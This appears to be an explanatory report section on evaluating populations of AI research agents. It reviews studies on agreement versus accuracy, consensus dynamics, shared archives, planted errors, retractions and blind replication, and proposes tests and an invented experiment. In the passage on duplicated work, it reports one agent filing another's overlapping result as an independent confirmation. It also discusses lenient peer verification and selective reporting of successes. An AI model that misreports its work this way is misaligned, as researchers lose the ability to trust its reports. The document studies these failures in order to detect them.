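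In another version, the researchers encouraged the agents to be creative. Those agents wrote the most notes of any version, at 9.6 each, and their notes scored highest for complexity, at 0.73. They also neglected to gather food, and their populations died out after an average of 108 steps.

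## What evidence would distinguish a productive population from a degenerate one?

In *TerraLingua*, the populations that wrote the most notes also died out soonest, so an observer who only counted notes would have ranked them as the most productive. Researchers need measurements that differ between populations whose work compounds and those that are collapsing or stagnating.

### Signs that both kinds of population show

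The volume of a population's work is weak evidence of its quality. *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark for automated research systems, found that neither the number of tokens a system used nor its cost predicted how good its papers were. Agreement is also weak evidence, since models can agree even on random strings.

Agents' ratings of one another's work can also look good whether the population is productive or degenerate. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents work for nearly 12 days on setting a language model's initial weights without training it. The agents published 1,703 contributions and 165 verifications. The verifications covered 95 pieces of work, each was done by an agent other than the author, and none reported a failure. If the verifiers would normally reject even 5% of such work, the chance of no rejections among 95 pieces would be under 1%. A rejection rate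 below 5% could mean that the work was reliable or that the verifiers were lenient. The score from a separate evaluation program, which improved from 3.39 to 1.899 (lower is better), is stronger evidence of progress.

Some confirmations are duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that made the same change to a program because one hadn't rechecked the shared log. When they noticed the overlap, one filed its result as an independent confirmation of the other's.

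Citations are evidence that agents use one another's work, but agents also use false results. In *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), agents contribute to a shared store of code and name the earlier contributions they drew on. On a set of programming tasks, later agents built on 94.7% of contributions. The agents declare these links themselves, so a link doesn't prove that the earlier work made a difference. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) notes that in human science, too, retracted papers often continue to receive favourable citations.

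### Six tests

These tests are more informative because a productive population and a degenerate one should give different results:

| Test | Productive population | Degenerate population | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track accuracy and agreement together | Accuracy rises over time | Agreement rises while accuracy stays flat or falls | Later questions may be easier or harder |
| Compare with independent agents on equal compute | The population does better | Independent agents do as well or better | The budgets may not really be equal |
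| Remove the shared archive | Later work gets worse | Later work stays the same or improves | Removal may change more than access to the archive |
| Plant errors | Agents correct most errors before others build on them | Errors persist and spread | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
| Withdraw a false result | Agents revise only the work that needed it | Agents keep relying on it, or discard sound work too | Agents that discard everything look responsive |
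| Have outsiders replicate results blind | Most results hold up | Many results fail | Good results may fail because their authors described the method badly |

A population needs to do well on several of them. One that corrects every planted error, for example, may still be stagnating.

### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

Researchers can regularly give the population questions whose answers only the researchers know, and record how often the agents agree and how often they are right. How well agreement indicates accuracy depends on the model and the task.

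Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's answers indicates that they are correct. The paper is motivated by the use of AI judges, but its experiment used exam questions. The answers were collected by 53 graduate students on a computer science course. For each question, a student collected 50 answers from a model in the GPT-4.1 family. Ding defined agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The correlation between agreement and the most common answer being right was always positive, but ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. For every model, it was higher on competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on science questions with four options.

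GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its agreement was among the least useful signs of a correct answer. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the science questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its answers at the same level of agreement were wrong 28% of the time. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Stopping once the answers agreed would have cut the number collected by 60% without making the majority answer less accurate. These models are old by late 2026, although in a small check of three Claude models, the most consistent one was also not the most accurate.

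Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They asked each question in several forms, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. Keeping only highly consistent answers retained 90% of all answers and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the errors remained. Comparing the two models would have missed many errors too. Both were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they had in common, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent.

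Neither study involved agents that could influence one another, so agreement in a real population could be an even weaker sign of accuracy. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small sample with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field. In a long-running population, someone would need to repeat that check, because conformity can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

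### Did discussion produce the consensus?

A group may agree only because its members would have given the same answer alone. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measures how much of a consensus comes from the discussion. Agents rate claims from 0 to 100, and Yang changes the opinions they see or start with.

The coupling gain measures how far an agent moves towards a neighbour's opinion. Yang shows an agent the same neighbour with different stated opinions and fits a line to the agent's responses. The gain is the line's slope, which is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if it copies the neighbour exactly. If moving the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 70 moves the agent's response from 40 to 55, the gain is 15/50, or 0.3. Among five leading models, the gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A number with no speaker attached had about the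 same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so the gain doesn't measure a specifically social influence.

A second test starts the same group from different opinions and compares its average opinion before and after discussion:

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

Here p is the opinion the model gives when asked alone, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the group returns to it. If p is 0 and the group's average opinion starts at 60, the average stays at 60 when κ is 0, falls to 30 when κ is 0.5, and falls to 0 when κ is 1.

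On debatable subjects such as remote work, groups of all four models tested stayed close to their starting average, which Yang calls genuine averaging. But on the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude groups ended near 2 wherever they started. Yang calls this an artefact of the model's prior belief.

These labels describe where a consensus came from, and the consensus labelled an artefact can be the more accurate of the two. When Yang asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen groups ended near the correct figure of 71 wherever they started. DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended close to where they started, even when that was badly wrong. A group that averages its members' answers can therefore adopt a false opening position, while a group that always returns to the model's default answer will repeat that model's errors.

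Simple averaging also fails to describe how models respond to groups. Across 15 models, those more influenced by one neighbour tended to be less influenced by a united group (correlation −0.48), which should not happen if agents took weighted averages of their neighbours' opinions. DeepSeek was the most influenced by one neighbour but hardly moved when a group argued against it in writing.

The correlation is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.07. The comparison also changed the format, because the single neighbour gave a number while the group wrote arguments. Format can't easily explain DeepSeek's result, since one neighbour's written argument still moved it, with a gain of 0.27. Movement towards a group better predicted what happened in discussions. Across 16 models, those that moved more tended to end with less disagreement (correlation of −0.70). Developers should therefore measure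 influence in the kind of group they plan to use, although Yang's groups had at most ten members.

### Independent agents and missing archives

A fair comparison gives independent agents the population's total budget, including the tokens it spends on reading messages, and selects from their results the same way. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. They also found that the settings that limit these tokens can be unreliable, particularly in Gemini 2.5, which can make groups look better than they are. The result may not apply to other kinds of work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without errors by dividing it into single steps.

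The choice of baseline matters as well. On the programming tasks, GitSwarm scored 79.4%, while a single agent repeatedly told to continue scored 65.1% on a comparable budget. The group outperformed one long attempt, but many separate attempts might also have done so. On a set of 30 mathematical proof problems, GitSwarm solved every one, but making separate attempts and picking the best with a perfect checker also solved all 30 and used fewer tokens.

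Removing the shared archive tests more directly whether agents benefit from earlier work. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), agents played a survival game like Minecraft. When they shared an edited memory, six of 30 agents obtained obsidian, which takes many steps to get. Only two did without sharing, though the difference could be luck. None did when the group shared its raw records without merging repeated failures into general rules. An archive may therefore be useless because of how agents write it, even if it contains the right information.

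The result can also depend on when the test ends. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), agents without shared knowledge still found strong programs, but took longer. A short test would therefore make shared knowledge look essential, even if a longer one might show no benefit.

Removing an archive can also change how much work agents do. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the full system reached an error of 0.9777 after 71 experiments, while isolated agents reached 0.9833 after 50, so the 21 extra experiments could explain some of the gap. An archive also adds text, which can distract agents, so a good control would replace it with an equally long archive about something else.

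### Planting errors and withdrawing results

Researchers can test error correction by adding false results to a copy of the archive, so the errors stay out of the real research, and tracking what agents do with them. Xie and colleagues count a false consensus when the share of agents relying on a false claim passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

The researchers also need a strict definition of a correction. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) planted mistakes in the specification of a physical model and asked an agent, which didn't know about the mistakes, to implement the specification exactly. The agent got credit only if it identified the mistake, named the affected equation and proposed a correction in its log. This rule excludes vague warnings, which an agent could attach to everything.

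A population that rejected every surprising claim would also catch many planted errors, so the test should include some surprising results that are true. If the population discarded these, it would lose the information it most needs, as in a hidden profile.

One run is not enough to tell whether a population is productive or degenerate, because the same starting point can lead to opposite outcomes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer questions from its notes and add each answer to them. Of 220 runs that began with 90% of the notes false, 173 ended with mostly false notes, 39 with mostly true ones, and only eight in between, so the average described very few of the runs. The same number of corrections helped more when they came early. Admitting only new notes that fitted the existing ones made things worse, because most of the existing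 ones were false. The experiment used one agent and its own notes, but a shared archive could behave similarly.

Withdrawing a false result tests whether agents also revise the work that depends on it. Some of that work may still be right for other reasons. Suppose a rule says to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. If B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice after losing priority.

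Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave problems like this to ten open models. When the withdrawal changed the right answer, the models answered correctly 93.1% of the time. When it left the right answer unchanged, they answered correctly only 46.7% of the time, although they had all answered correctly before the withdrawal. A test containing only conclusions that should change would have missed this weakness. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, while telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped less. These were small and medium-sized models, and stronger ones may do better.

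Corrections of real errors can provide the same evidence without anyone planting an error. For example, the agents run by Gusev and Bernal Neira had to withdraw many certificates but had no reason to treat the bounds as false.

### Replication by outsiders

In a blind replication, people or agents outside the population receive a question and a method, but not the reported answer. Agents inside the population can only partly replace them. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about ten thousand research agents organised into labs that compete for computing time. One lab reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computation. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested the underlying claim and reached different conclusions. This is more encouraging than automatic agreement because it shows that the labs could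 contradict a popular result, but nobody outside the population has reviewed the papers yet.

A failed replication doesn't always mean the original result was wrong. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) examined 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature* and found that 11 didn't specify a unique way to reproduce the result. The replicator may also be at fault. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, failed to replicate several results the researchers had good reason to trust. A successful replication can mislead too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that several laboratories could reproduce the same false result if their software shares a defect.

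Researchers can correct for some of these problems by first testing the replicators on results already known to be true or false. Suppose they reproduce 80% of true results and 10% of false ones. If they then reproduce 59% of the population's results, the share that is true is about

(0.59 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.70

An uncorrected count would have suggested 59%. The correction works only if the known results are about as hard to replicate as the population's.

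### A study of a research population

One experiment can combine these tests. In the following invented example, agents answer short research questions with a claim, data and code. An outside checker can test each claim in about an hour, using data the agents have never seen.

The researchers create 80 groups of ten agents, all with the same model, tools and computing budget. They choose 40 groups at random to share an archive. In the other 40, each agent keeps only its own notes. Every week for six weeks, the groups receive new questions drawn at random from one large pool, so the later questions are no harder on average.

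The researchers check each group's answers to ten randomly chosen questions from the first week and ten from the last. A missing answer counts as a failure. Before they check the answers, a program removes any sign of the group, the week or the archive. The 1,600 checks would take one person about a year.

The main result is how much more groups with an archive improve than groups without one. If about half the answers are right, and the true improvement varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error for this difference is about 11 points either way. Halving the number of groups to 40 and checking four times as many answers from each would give a similar margin but take twice as many checks. Answers from one group depend on the same archive, so adding groups is more informative than checking more answers from each.

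Before the experiment, the researchers decide that an extra gain of 15 points would matter in practice. If even the top of the margin falls below 15, the result counts against compounding on that scale. Three possible results would be:

| With an archive | Without an archive | Extra gain and margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 58% | 40% to 45% | 13 points (2 to 24) | The archive helped the work compound |
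| 40% to 47% | 40% to 45% | 2 points (−9 to 13) | Evidence against a 15-point gain |
| 40% to 31% | 40% to 45% | −14 points (−25 to −3) | The archive did harm, and the groups were collapsing if agreement or output grew |

An extra gain of 7 points would be inconclusive, because its margin of error would run from −4 to 18 points. If the true extra gain is zero or 15 points, the experiment has about a three-in-four chance of giving a clear result.

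A follow-up could show whether the archive's contents caused the improvement. The researchers would give each new agent the archive from the first week, the archive from the last week, or one from an unrelated project, then ask every agent the same questions. If the last week's archive helped no more than the first week's, the later entries added nothing useful for those questions.

Asaria and colleagues plan a related comparison, in which populations organised in different ways would receive the same research calls and computing budget. AI reviewers would score the papers, and people would then read those that score above a threshold. Reading a random sample of the rest as well would show how often the AI reviewers reject good work.

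### Late results, hidden failures and changing models

Many research claims can't be checked in an hour. A new material may need months of testing, and agents will build on the claim in the meantime. Researchers can save dated copies of the archive and return to them once the result is known. They can also use quicker but possibly unreliable measurements. In one GitSwarm project, agents rejected a promising change to a language model after testing it on 128 examples. Other agents tested it on 512 and found that it worked. A later analysis found that the smaller test had ranked five of 12 pairs of models wrongly, and the larger test only one.

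Selective reporting can make a population look productive when it is only trying more things. If 5% of useless methods appear to work by luck, 100 attempts will produce about five false successes and 1,000 attempts about 50. Chauhan measures this distortion as the share of published claims presented as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, the rough estimate is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. Agents can reduce the problem by recording every attempt before starting it. Checkers can then sample from that list, including abandoned attempts.

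A model upgrade during the experiment can make later work better even if the archive is useless. The simplest solution is to keep the same version throughout. If that is impossible, every group should switch on the same day, and some agents should continue with the old version. Researchers also need to record the exact version. Ding couldn't recover which versions the students had used and had to repeat part of the experiment. For populations that change models, Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the claims accepted by AI reviewers, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit after each model change.

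When a task has no agreed answer, researchers can't measure accuracy, but outside judges can compare early and late work without knowing which is which. If they usually prefer the late work, it has improved by their standards, though other judges might disagree. Researchers should report how much the judges differ as well as their average preference. They can also measure parts of the task that do have an answer. For the fantasy games that Anthropic's agents built, testers could time how long new players take to learn the rules, even if they never agree on whether a game is fun.
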